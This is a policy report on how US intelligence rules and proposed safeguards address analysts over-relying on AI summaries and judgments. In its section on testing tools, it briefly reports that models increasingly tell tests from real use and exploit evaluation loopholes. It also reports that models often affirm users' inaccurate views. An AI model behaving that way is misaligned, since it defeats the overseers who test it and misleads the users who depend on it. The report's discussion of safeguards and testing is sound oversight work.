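NSPM-11 binds agency heads more than their analysts. It makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use complies with the Constitution and the law and respects Americans' civil liberties. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but has no rule on citing AI or checking its output. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in name only. That criticism concerns unlawful surveillance, which is a separate problem from analysts trusting inaccurate AI summaries in good faith.

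The White House gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which call for testing and human oversight where AI has serious consequences, so it could restore some of the old safeguards. Each intelligence agency must then bring its own rules into line with the policy and review them every year. Officials also had until 3 October to produce a training curriculum on the abilities and limits of AI and standard methods for testing it. It is unclear whether they met either deadline.

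The White House assigned the policy jointly to its budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems. President Trump re-established that committee a week after NSPM-11, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. Its main job is computer security, so it will know how to protect a chatbot from intruders, but it does not usually deal with how analysts should weigh the chatbot's answers.

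### What Congress requires

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes that year's intelligence authorization act. It is binding law, so neither a president nor a director of national intelligence can rescind it. Most of its AI provisions apply to the director and the agency heads.

Each agency head must track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its efficacy and trustworthiness. Congress did not specify how often or by what measure, and did not require agencies to publish the results. The community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the director, must set testing standards in proportion to risk. The act's examples of common uses are translation and two kinds of object recognition in images, which are easier to score than summaries or key judgments. The official could add summaries and key judgments but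 is not required to.

Congress also extended the intelligence community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models that agencies run on classified systems, such as a commercial chatbot inside the CIA. Congress ordered the removal of the Chinese application DeepSeek from intelligence systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

Some provisions cover analytic standards more generally. Training in ICD 203 must now be a separate course that explains how to report concerns. ODNI must survey staff across the community every year about objectivity. Five agencies, including the NSA and the DIA, must also run their own surveys at least once a year for two years. These must ask about bias, which products are most prone to it, and whether staff reported their concerns, but Congress did not require a question about AI.

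### Who checks, and what happens after a breach?

None of these texts names a penalty for an analyst who relies too heavily on AI.

| Text | Force in late 2026 | Who checks | Consequence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Binds agencies and analysts | Agency evaluators, ODNI, analytic ombuds | Findings go into training and reports to Congress |
| ICD 505 | Probably still binds agencies and staff, with gaps | Chief AI officers, agency audits, oversight offices | Agencies must respond to misuse and bad outputs |
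| 2020 principles and framework | Advice, except where ICD 505 requires them | Agencies' own officials | None |
| NSM-25 and its framework | Rescinded | Nobody | None |
| NSPM-11 | Binds agency heads | White House and agency heads | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly flout its policies |
| 2026 authorization act | Binds the director and agency heads | Congressional committees | None in the provisions on AI and standards |

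An agency can still discipline its staff or withdraw a product, as the CIA did in February with some of the 19 products. But under NSPM-11, only suppliers face a specific loss.

ICD 505 requires chief AI officers both to speed up the adoption of AI and to oversee it, and reports of misuse go to them. An officer whose success depends on wider use has reason not to welcome reports that analysts are using the chatbot badly. ODNI partly addresses this conflict by also sending such reports to "appropriate oversight offices." ODNI also lets agencies waive the minimum risk practices themselves, though they must normally report each waiver within three days.

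An analyst with a complaint about tradecraft starts inside her agency. If that fails, or she believes her complaint won't stay confidential, she can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, a senior official who holds no other post there. Suppose she thinks her supervisor let a chatbot write the key judgments on a missile test and nobody examined them. ICD 203 has no rule on AI, but she can complain that the judgments omit alternatives or misstate their confidence. The ombuds can advise her, arbitrate, make recommendations and start an inquiry, but ODNI does not list a power to make an agency correct the judgments.

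The people who grade finished products may not catch many problems either. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study done before analysts had chatbots, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran two controlled experiments and found limits on how reliably people apply the ICD 203 criteria to intelligence products. They still thought that the directive, properly applied, could make analysis more precise and accountable.

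Inspectors general audit and investigate their agencies, take complaints in confidence and report to Congress. They could check, for example, whether an agency had done the audits ICD 505 requires. They can recommend changes but not order them. The congressional intelligence committees have more leverage because they authorise the agencies' budgets. They can also give instructions outside the text of a law. In its *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the Senate Intelligence Committee said the executive branch "shall comply with" the directions in its report on the 2026 act. Much of what the committees learn stays secret, so the public has to trust that they ask about AI.

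Some of these oversight bodies have lost people. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, whose office can examine military intelligence agencies. That August, ODNI announced it would cut its staff by more than 40%, and Congress later told it to submit a plan for how many people it needs. The ombuds and the officials who review products from the whole community work at ODNI. There seem to be no public figures on whether their offices shrank, but Congress has given ODNI an extra annual survey to run and wants a list of every product that staff report to the ombuds. Pending bills for 2027 would expand oversight of the community's AI, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, but this would help only if staff have time to do the extra work.

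### Allied rules

The allies do not seem to have published anything more precise for analysts. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, though both may adopt parts of it voluntarily. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can still examine whether the agencies act legally and properly, including when they use AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published a paper on the ethics of AI in 2021, but its principles give an outsider little to test an analyst's work against.

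When British police make mistakes with AI, as in the West Midlands case, outside inspectors can publish what went wrong. US analysts may have more written guidance on AI than those officers had, but no comparable body is likely to publish an account of an analyst's mistake.

### Questions that no public rule answers

An agency may have answered some of these for its own staff in documents that it keeps secret. An analyst who had only the public rules would still need to ask:

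- **How many of the cited reports do I have to open?** ICD 505 makes her responsible for the analysis and ICD 203 sets standards for the page, but neither gives a minimum.
- **May a model draft the key judgments, or choose between "likely" and "very likely"?** ODNI leaves appropriate use to each agency. The CIA wants its AI co-workers to help draft key judgments, so its answer to the first half seems to be yes.
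- **Will I know if a chatbot wrote the paragraph I am citing from another agency?** The notice rule may help, but a label on a page can easily get lost when somebody copies one sentence from it. ODNI wants AI outputs to be traceable only "to the maximum extent practicable".
- **Do I have to keep my questions and the chatbot's answers?** General laws on government records may cover them. The public AI rules do not say whether she must save a conversation or for how long, although anyone investigating a false claim would want to read it first.
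- **Can I refuse to use the tool?** She may reject what it produces, when appropriate. No public rule requires her to use it, and none protects her if her manager asks why she spent the whole day reading forty reports herself.

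## Which safeguards have been proposed, and is there evidence that they work?

Analysts, researchers and vendors have proposed at least a dozen safeguards against over-reliance, but hardly anyone has tested them on intelligence analysts. The best experiments come from other kinds of work. They support measures that make people think before they see the AI's answer, or that make the answer quick to check, though even these have failed in some settings.

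Every safeguard also takes time, and the CIA wants to adopt AI quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." That is a fair objection to banning AI tools, but most of these proposals would let analysts keep using them.

### Rewriting the standards

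McMahon wants ODNI to add a short passage to ICD 203, under the standard on objectivity. Analysts who used generative AI to inform a judgment would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limits the passage to assessments and judgments, so it would not cover the large amount of material that programs sort and translate beforehand.

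ICD 505, issued seven months after McMahon's paper, made analysts accountable for work that draws on AI. His wording would add to that, because an analyst can be accountable for a judgment she copied. But a breach would be hard to detect. Our missile analyst's supervisor could ask her why she rejected a rehearsal as an explanation, and he would know she had copied the judgment if she had to reopen the chatbot to answer. His question wouldn't expose the copying if she had absorbed the chatbot's reasons and could recite them, sincerely believing they were hers. The passage would be easy to add and would make the agency's expectations clear to honest analysts, but there seems to be no evidence that it would change what they do.

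McMahon also proposes a standing working group to study how AI affects the standards and whether the tools improve analysis. The group would recommend changes to the directive and to training. It would partly address SCSP's complaint about overcautious managers, since it could recommend loosening limits as well as tightening them.

His third idea is a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. Both would include people from the agencies, technology, law, universities and business. In the missile case, the first committee might describe three agencies using the same chatbot before the summit. The second might notice that each agency could receive the ministry official's report in different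 words, so that the same report is counted more than once. ODNI could then require analysts to trace each report to its original source before coordination.

This would take busy people a few weeks, and it would prevent only the failures they anticipated. McMahon does not report a trial of it, and ODNI does not seem to have adopted any of the three ideas.

### Disclosing what AI contributed

Debora Pfaff, in her article for the CIA's journal, calls for "epistemic transparency," which would require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform calls for much the same, and would also have analysts disclose the data that went into the AI and their reasons for choosing a model. It says ICD 505 has provisions meant to address this but calls them insufficient.

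Full disclosure of AI use is probably impossible. For the page on the missile test, a search program ranked several thousand items and another program translated the intercepted call. A chatbot summarised forty reports and suggested a paragraph on alternatives, and our analyst rewrote half of that paragraph. A complete account would be longer than the page, and she could not write one anyway, because she doesn't know how the search program ranked the items she never saw. McMahon raised this difficulty in 2024, and it has grown as developers build AI into ordinary search.

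A more modest version looks feasible. The software would keep the detailed record, and the analyst would declare only whether AI had drafted or shaped a judgment. Her supervisor could open the record to see which paragraphs came from the chatbot and what she had asked it. The prompts are worth keeping because Okumura's experiment suggests that the wording of a question can determine whether the answer mentions alternatives.

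The record should also include what the analyst gave the chatbot to read. Daniel Suitor, an engineer at Legion Intelligence, which sells AI for intelligence work, makes this point in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. If an analyst pastes only the body of a report into an AI system, her reviewer won't know what she left out. Suppose it was a warning that the ministry official had exaggerated before. The summary would be faithful to the text the chatbot received, and the supervisor would have no reason to object. Suitor wants agencies to demand systems that preserve this context. His employer would benefit from that, but he is right that reviewers lack this information.

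The main objection to labeling AI-written text is that analysts who expect a label to bring extra questions have a reason to understate the AI's role. Readers will also stop noticing labels if every page carries one. No public experiment seems to have measured whether labels help intelligence reviewers catch more errors. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed drafts, with the AI-written paragraphs marked for only one group.

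### Deciding before asking the AI

One proposed safeguard against blind trust is to have the AI give reasons for its answer, but the experimental results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations even when they were wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

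Cognitive forcing interrupts the user's automatic acceptance of the AI's recommendation, for example by hiding it until she has committed to an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a doctor may have to name another possible diagnosis before settling on one. In tasks with a single decision, such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to *AI Watchdog*.

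Cognitive forcing functions can reduce over-reliance, but people tend to dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research by Buçinca and colleagues in which they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. It notes that stricter steps led to better decisions but made the system less pleasant to use. Too much interruption can also add to mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust in the tool. Analysts who had to click through several screens before every question would probably switch to another tool.

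Forcing steps do not always work either. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations in a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They worked particularly badly for people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. This is worrying for intelligence agencies, because judging whether a patient will become violent resembles their work more than most laboratory tasks do. Both involve predicting what a person will do from incomplete evidence.

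A simple forcing step could require our analyst to record her own estimate before she asks the chatbot about the missile test. She writes that she thinks a test is 60% likely, a rehearsal 25% and a display staged for satellites 15%. The software stores her estimate with the time before the chatbot answers. Her supervisor can later see how much she changed her estimate and ask why. Because she has written down all three hypotheses, an answer that mentions only one is less likely to make her forget the others.

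One safeguard is for analysts to keep their own estimates out of the prompts they give a chatbot. *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, an article by former intelligence officers in The Cipher Brief, cites a study in *Science* which found that eleven leading models often affirmed users' views even when those views were inaccurate. If analysts tell the chatbot what they expect to happen, its agreement is little evidence that they are right.

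The agency could also use the stored estimates to check whether the AI improves analysts' judgment. Suppose she began at 60%, moved to 80% after reading the chatbot's answer, and A did not launch. Her Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, rose from 0.36 to 0.64, so the chatbot made her forecast worse. One case is not enough to judge by, since she might have had good reasons to move and been unlucky. After two hundred such cases, the agency could estimate whether its analysts' forecasts tend to become more accurate after they read the chatbot's answers, and on which subjects.

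Having analysts write down their own judgment before they consult the AI doesn't help with summaries. An analyst who needs the chatbot to read forty reports has no basis for a judgment until it has read them. She could read five herself first, but those might be unrepresentative. Writing down a judgment may also make her less willing to revise it, which is a risk for people like the national-security forecasters who gave an algorithm's advice too little weight.

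The evidence is also limited because most of the successful experiments involved one question and one recommendation. By the tenth exchange with a chatbot, the previous nine have partly shaped an analyst's view. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulative tactics in a long conversation with an AI.

### Using several models and assigning dissent

Pfaff worries that AI will push analysts towards the most common interpretation, and recommends using several models together with human judgment. Shared errors limit how much this can help. In Kohli's test, nine models were worth only about two independent ones, and the strongest recent models also tend to fail together. If three chatbots all expect a missile test, our analyst should be only a little more confident than if one did. Disagreement among them is more useful, because she can use it to decide what to check.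 A second model is probably worth its modest cost for this reason, as long as nobody presents the models' agreement as corroboration.

She could also assign the models different jobs. One could summarise the case for a test, while another looks only for evidence against it without seeing that summary. Okumura's models usually produced alternatives when asked in a follow-up to reconsider. There seems to be no public study of whether analysts make better judgments when they receive such a counter-argument.

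Assigned dissent is much older than AI. US agencies introduced devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to a history by James Marchio in Studies in Intelligence (2023). Shortly before the war, most Israeli and American analysts had judged an attack unlikely. Pfaff wants agencies to emphasise or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.

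Colleagues know that a devil's advocate has been told to disagree, so they can listen politely and change nothing. A chatbot in that role would be even easier to dismiss, since it will argue any side on request. A human dissenter who has read the reports can at least keep pressing her objections. The case for structured techniques is not much stronger, since they have had disappointing results with both British analysts and AI models. Agencies might do better to choose a dissenter who has not used the chatbot on that question, since her view is most likely to be independent of it.

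### Making the output easier to check

The finding that explanations help only when checking takes little effort suggests that tool features are more likely to work if they make checking easier. Linked citations, for example, make false claims much easier to catch. Suppose a summary says that the order to test has gone out, and a link opens the exact sentence in the official's report. Our analyst can check that claim in thirty seconds. Without the link, she might have to search a twelve-page document, and at five o'clock she might not bother.

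Linked citations do almost nothing to reveal omissions. To make sure that a summary left out nothing important, an analyst would have to read every source report. A link can also mislead when the cited passage partly supports a wrong answer, as it did for most of the dermatologists in that position in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Linked citations are worth having, but an agency that relies on them alone is protected against only some errors.

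*AI Watchdog* describes a data analysis system that splits a task into smaller goals and assumptions, which the user can edit. People who used it were better able to verify and steer the results. An equivalent for intelligence might list "the ministry official is in a position to know" as an assumption and let our analyst remove it to see whether the conclusion changes. Partial solutions seem less promising. When an AI gave them, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced that reliance more.

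Provenance records would extend the same principle to the whole assessment. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the finished document as the main product with a searchable log of the analysis, including the alternatives considered and the biases of each source. The log would help an analyst who later takes over the subject, but a decision-maker with ten minutes would still want a short finished document. The log would also be very valuable to a foreign spy, since a record of every question US analysts ask about another country's missiles would reveal what they do not know.

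The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform warns that a high-quality visual can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. It proposes overlays and pop-ups that show uncertainty on maps and dashboards, as words like "probably" do in text. For instance, a 3D model of the launch site could use grey for the parts an analyst had guessed. The article cites no test of such displays, and they would be useless if they showed an AI model's poorly calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

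Designers can also add a step in which a model verifies claims before anyone relies on them. Liu and Gao, who found that models accepted false assurances from a code-analysis program, tried eight ways of presenting the program's notes. The best instruction told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the examples used to develop it, but the gain did not hold up on new ones. Checking each note in a separate call to the model, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. In a test they had specified in advance, on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

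The result is limited to computer code, where the text given to the model contains the answer. Still, it suggests that agencies should not expect much from adding "check your sources carefully" to a chatbot's instructions. A separate step that checks a claim of "two independent sources" by tracing both reports to their origin is more likely to work.

### What has REASON achieved?

In 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity launched REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), a programme to build a tool based on analytic tradecraft. According to Bokhari, the software reviews analysts' draft reports, points out relevant evidence they have missed, including evidence against their view, and checks the logic of their argument.

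REASON combines several of the better ideas above. It makes the analyst think first, then gives her suggestions she can check by opening the reports it found. It is also one of the few designs aimed at omissions. If our analyst's draft ignored a report that the fuel trucks had driven home, REASON should show her that report.

No results from the programme seem to be public, about three years after its launch. If the software suggests twenty reports for each draft and only one matters, analysts will probably stop looking at the suggestions after a few weeks. If it misses important reports, analysts may take a lack of suggestions as proof that their draft is complete, which would be a new form of over-reliance. An agency could test for both problems by removing an important report from the evidence that analysts see, then counting how often the software finds it and how often analysts use it.

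### What to delegate, and to whom

Martin argues in his essay for the CIA that intelligence is a delegation. If so, an analyst who gives forty reports to a chatbot is delegating part of the work a second time, and the White House official who agreed to rely on her may know nothing about the chatbot. A reasonable rule is therefore that she should delegate only what she can still answer for, either because she can check the result or because somebody has tested the tool on that kind of task.

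Former officers in The Cipher Brief would manage AI as they once managed human sources. Before choosing a tool, they would ask similar questions about its record on the specific type of task, where it tends to fill gaps with made-up information, how recent its information is, and whether it indicates when it lacks an answer. Two of them once ran well-placed sources whose reports checked out for months, until it emerged that the sources had been filling gaps with plausible inference.

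One proposal is to keep a separate record of an AI tool's performance on each task, which is better than treating the tool as a source with one overall reputation. An agency can build such a record quickly for translation. For example, fluent speakers could grade two hundred translated calls, and the agency might find that the software handles officers' small talk well but often gets unit nicknames wrong.

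Accuracy is much harder to measure for predictions about a foreign leader. Suppose a chatbot that imitates A's president correctly predicts nine of his last twelve major decisions. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. Its training text may also have included what the president did, in which case it was repeating some of the answers rather than predicting them. An agency that followed the officers' advice would let analysts rely on the translator but use the chatbot only to rehearse arguments.

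Unlike a human source, a model can change overnight when its vendor updates it, and its earlier record may then no longer apply. The former officers say they are not AI experts, and their evidence comes from experience and analogy. But their questions take little effort to ask, and agencies would benefit from writing down the answers.

Time pressure can undo such rules. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that systems that reward speed and easily read results can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, usually without an immediate error to alert anyone. Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, wants analysts to explicitly choose a "posture". For example, our analyst might write at the start whether she is giving a quick update or a considered judgment, so that neither she nor her supervisor later mistakes one for the other.

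### Testing the tools

ICD 505 already requires agencies to decide whether each AI tool suits each use, but it is hard to know how much testing is enough. If a summarising tool makes no serious error in 100 test summaries, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. An analyst who uses it 500 times a year could then see about 15 seriously wrong summaries. To bring the upper limit down to 0.3%, the agency would need about 1,000 summaries without a serious error, each checked by someone who had read the original reports. The vendor may release new versions of the tool before that testing is finished.

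Some models also behave differently during tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They are mainly concerned that testers might miss dangerous abilities, and it is less obvious why a summarising tool would behave well only during tests. Agencies would still be wise to test with old files in the ordinary working software, so that the test resembles normal use.

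Laboratory results may not carry over to a busy office. The British government's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* urges developers to move AI out of the laboratory and test it in messy working conditions. Such a trial would measure how the analyst and the tool perform together, on a real deadline and with a supervisor who has many other drafts to read. It costs more than a benchmark, but it would show the agency how well analysts use the tool in their daily work.

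Automatic checkers also need testing. The CIA plans to have its AI co-workers compare drafts with tradecraft standards, Government Executive reports. *DREAM* (2026), which presents a method for grading AI-written research reports, shows how such a checker can fail. Its test used ten questions that required careful analysis, with two fluent reports on each, one sound and one with planted reasoning errors. An existing automated grader marked the flawed reports down by only about 9% on average, and often scored them above the sound ones. The paper's own grader marked them down by about 40%.

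The test used only ten questions, and the team had an interest in seeing its own method win. Still, the first result is a clear warning that a checker that scores mostly on good prose would pass a page that overlooked the rehearsal, and the supervisor would see that page marked as passed.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An agency can test its human reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they catch. Airport security has long done something similar, with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

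Agencies can also use the method to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose an agency plants 20 false statements in a month's drafts. Reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%, and also find nine real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those nine are about 60% of the total, so there were around 15 and reviewers missed about six. The estimate is rough with only 20 planted errors, because the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they caught 60% of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

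The main weakness of planting errors is that they may not resemble real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and find, but the errors that matter most are often omissions. The agency should therefore also remove information, for instance by cutting the report of the trucks driving home from a summary, and see whether anyone asks about it.

Reviewers may resent the test as a trick, and if a planted falsehood reached the President's Daily Brief, the programme would end and several people would lose their jobs. Using copies of old drafts would keep planted errors out of the Brief, but people who know they are being tested read more carefully than usual. No intelligence agency seems to have published results from such a test. Of all the measures discussed here, an agency would probably learn the most about its own situation from this test, and for the least money.

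Bokhari suggests adding staff to check AI output alongside the analysts, and doing a final review for hallucinations before an assessment goes out. Dedicated checkers might have the time that supervisors lack. But they would cost money while agencies are shedding staff, and earlier reviewers might be less careful if they know someone else will check later. Agencies could plant errors to test whether the extra review catches enough to justify its cost.

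### Logs and reviews after failures

Pfaff wants agencies to keep audit logs and to review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. West Midlands Police took weeks to admit the source of its claim about a football match that never happened. A log of the force's Copilot searches could have identified that source within hours.

Reviews after failures miss assessments that contained an AI error but turned out right by luck. Agencies would learn more by also reviewing a random sample of assessments that turned out well. Analysts may also dislike the logs because supervisors can read every question. An analyst might then avoid asking questions that seem foolish, even though these are among the better uses of a chatbot. An agency could reduce this fear by opening the detailed log only for a sample or after an error.

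### Training, and practice without AI

Almost everyone who proposes safeguards recommends training. McMahon wants a basic course on AI for the whole intelligence community, and Pfaff wants analysts to learn about hallucination, bias and overconfidence. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, argues that analysts need to know enough to use AI outputs but don't need the specialised statistics and computing required to build the tools. This is sensible, since few analysts have time to learn those skills on top of the subjects they cover.

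The evidence that training prevents over-reliance is mixed. West Point cadets resisted bad advice very well, but nobody knows whether their courses were the reason, and a little knowledge of AI may even make people more willing to follow its advice. An agency could therefore test analysts before and after a course, using a mix of right and wrong AI outputs. A good course would make analysts reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones.

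Analysts also lose what they learned in training if they don't practice. Pfaff asks how agencies can prevent skills from deteriorating, but her recommendations don't include regular work without AI. Such practice would be easy to arrange. If our analyst handles fifty batches of reports a year and the chatbot saves her five hours on each, reading five of those batches herself would take an extra 25 hours a year, or about three working days.

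In return she would stay in practice, and the agency could compare her own summaries with the chatbot's. If hers mentioned a report that the chatbot had left out, the agency would discover an omission that checking citations could not reveal. The evidence for this measure is indirect and comes mainly from the Polish doctors, who found fewer growths on their own after getting used to AI than they had before. Managers would also have to protect those three days from urgent requests, which may be harder than persuading the analysts.

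### The safeguards compared

The ratings below describe the evidence that each measure reduces or exposes over-reliance. A measure is labeled "proposed" if no US intelligence agency seems to have announced adopting it.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-judgment passage in ICD 203 | AI's view replaces the analyst's | None published | Proposed in 2024 |
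| Working group and pre-mortem | Unforeseen misuse | None published for AI in analysis | Proposed in 2024 |
| Labels on AI contributions, saved prompts | Undisclosed use, lost provenance | No direct test | ICD 505 requires some notice; saving prompts is proposed |
| Judgment recorded before AI's answer | Automation bias, forgotten hypotheses | Moderate but mixed; none on analysts | No public requirement |
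| Several models | One model's errors and framing | Weak, because models share errors | Proposed |
| Assigned dissent | Missing alternatives | Weak for AI-assisted work | Old practice; use with AI undocumented |
| Linked citations | False or unsupported claims | Moderate where checking is quick; poor for omissions | Available in some tools |
| Separate verification of each claim | False assurances accepted by a second model | One clear gain and one uncertain gain, both on code | Experimental |
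| REASON | Missed evidence, weak logic | No published results | Research programme begun in 2023 |
| Delegation by record on each task | Inappropriate use | Experience and analogy | ICD 505 requires a decision on suitability; the rest is proposed |
| Testing by task before release | Unreliable tools | Good for countable errors, poor for judgments | Required by ICD 505; results unpublished |
| Planted errors | Inattentive review, weak automatic checkers | Good for measuring, unproven as a cure | No public use in intelligence |
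| Extra fact-checkers | Hallucinations in finished assessments | No direct test | Proposed |
| Audit logs and reviews after failures | Repeated or untraceable errors | No direct test | ICD 505 requires audits; fuller logs are proposed |
| AI training | Too much or too little trust | Mixed | White House ordered a curriculum |
| Regular work without AI | Skill loss, unnoticed omissions | Indirect | No public requirement |
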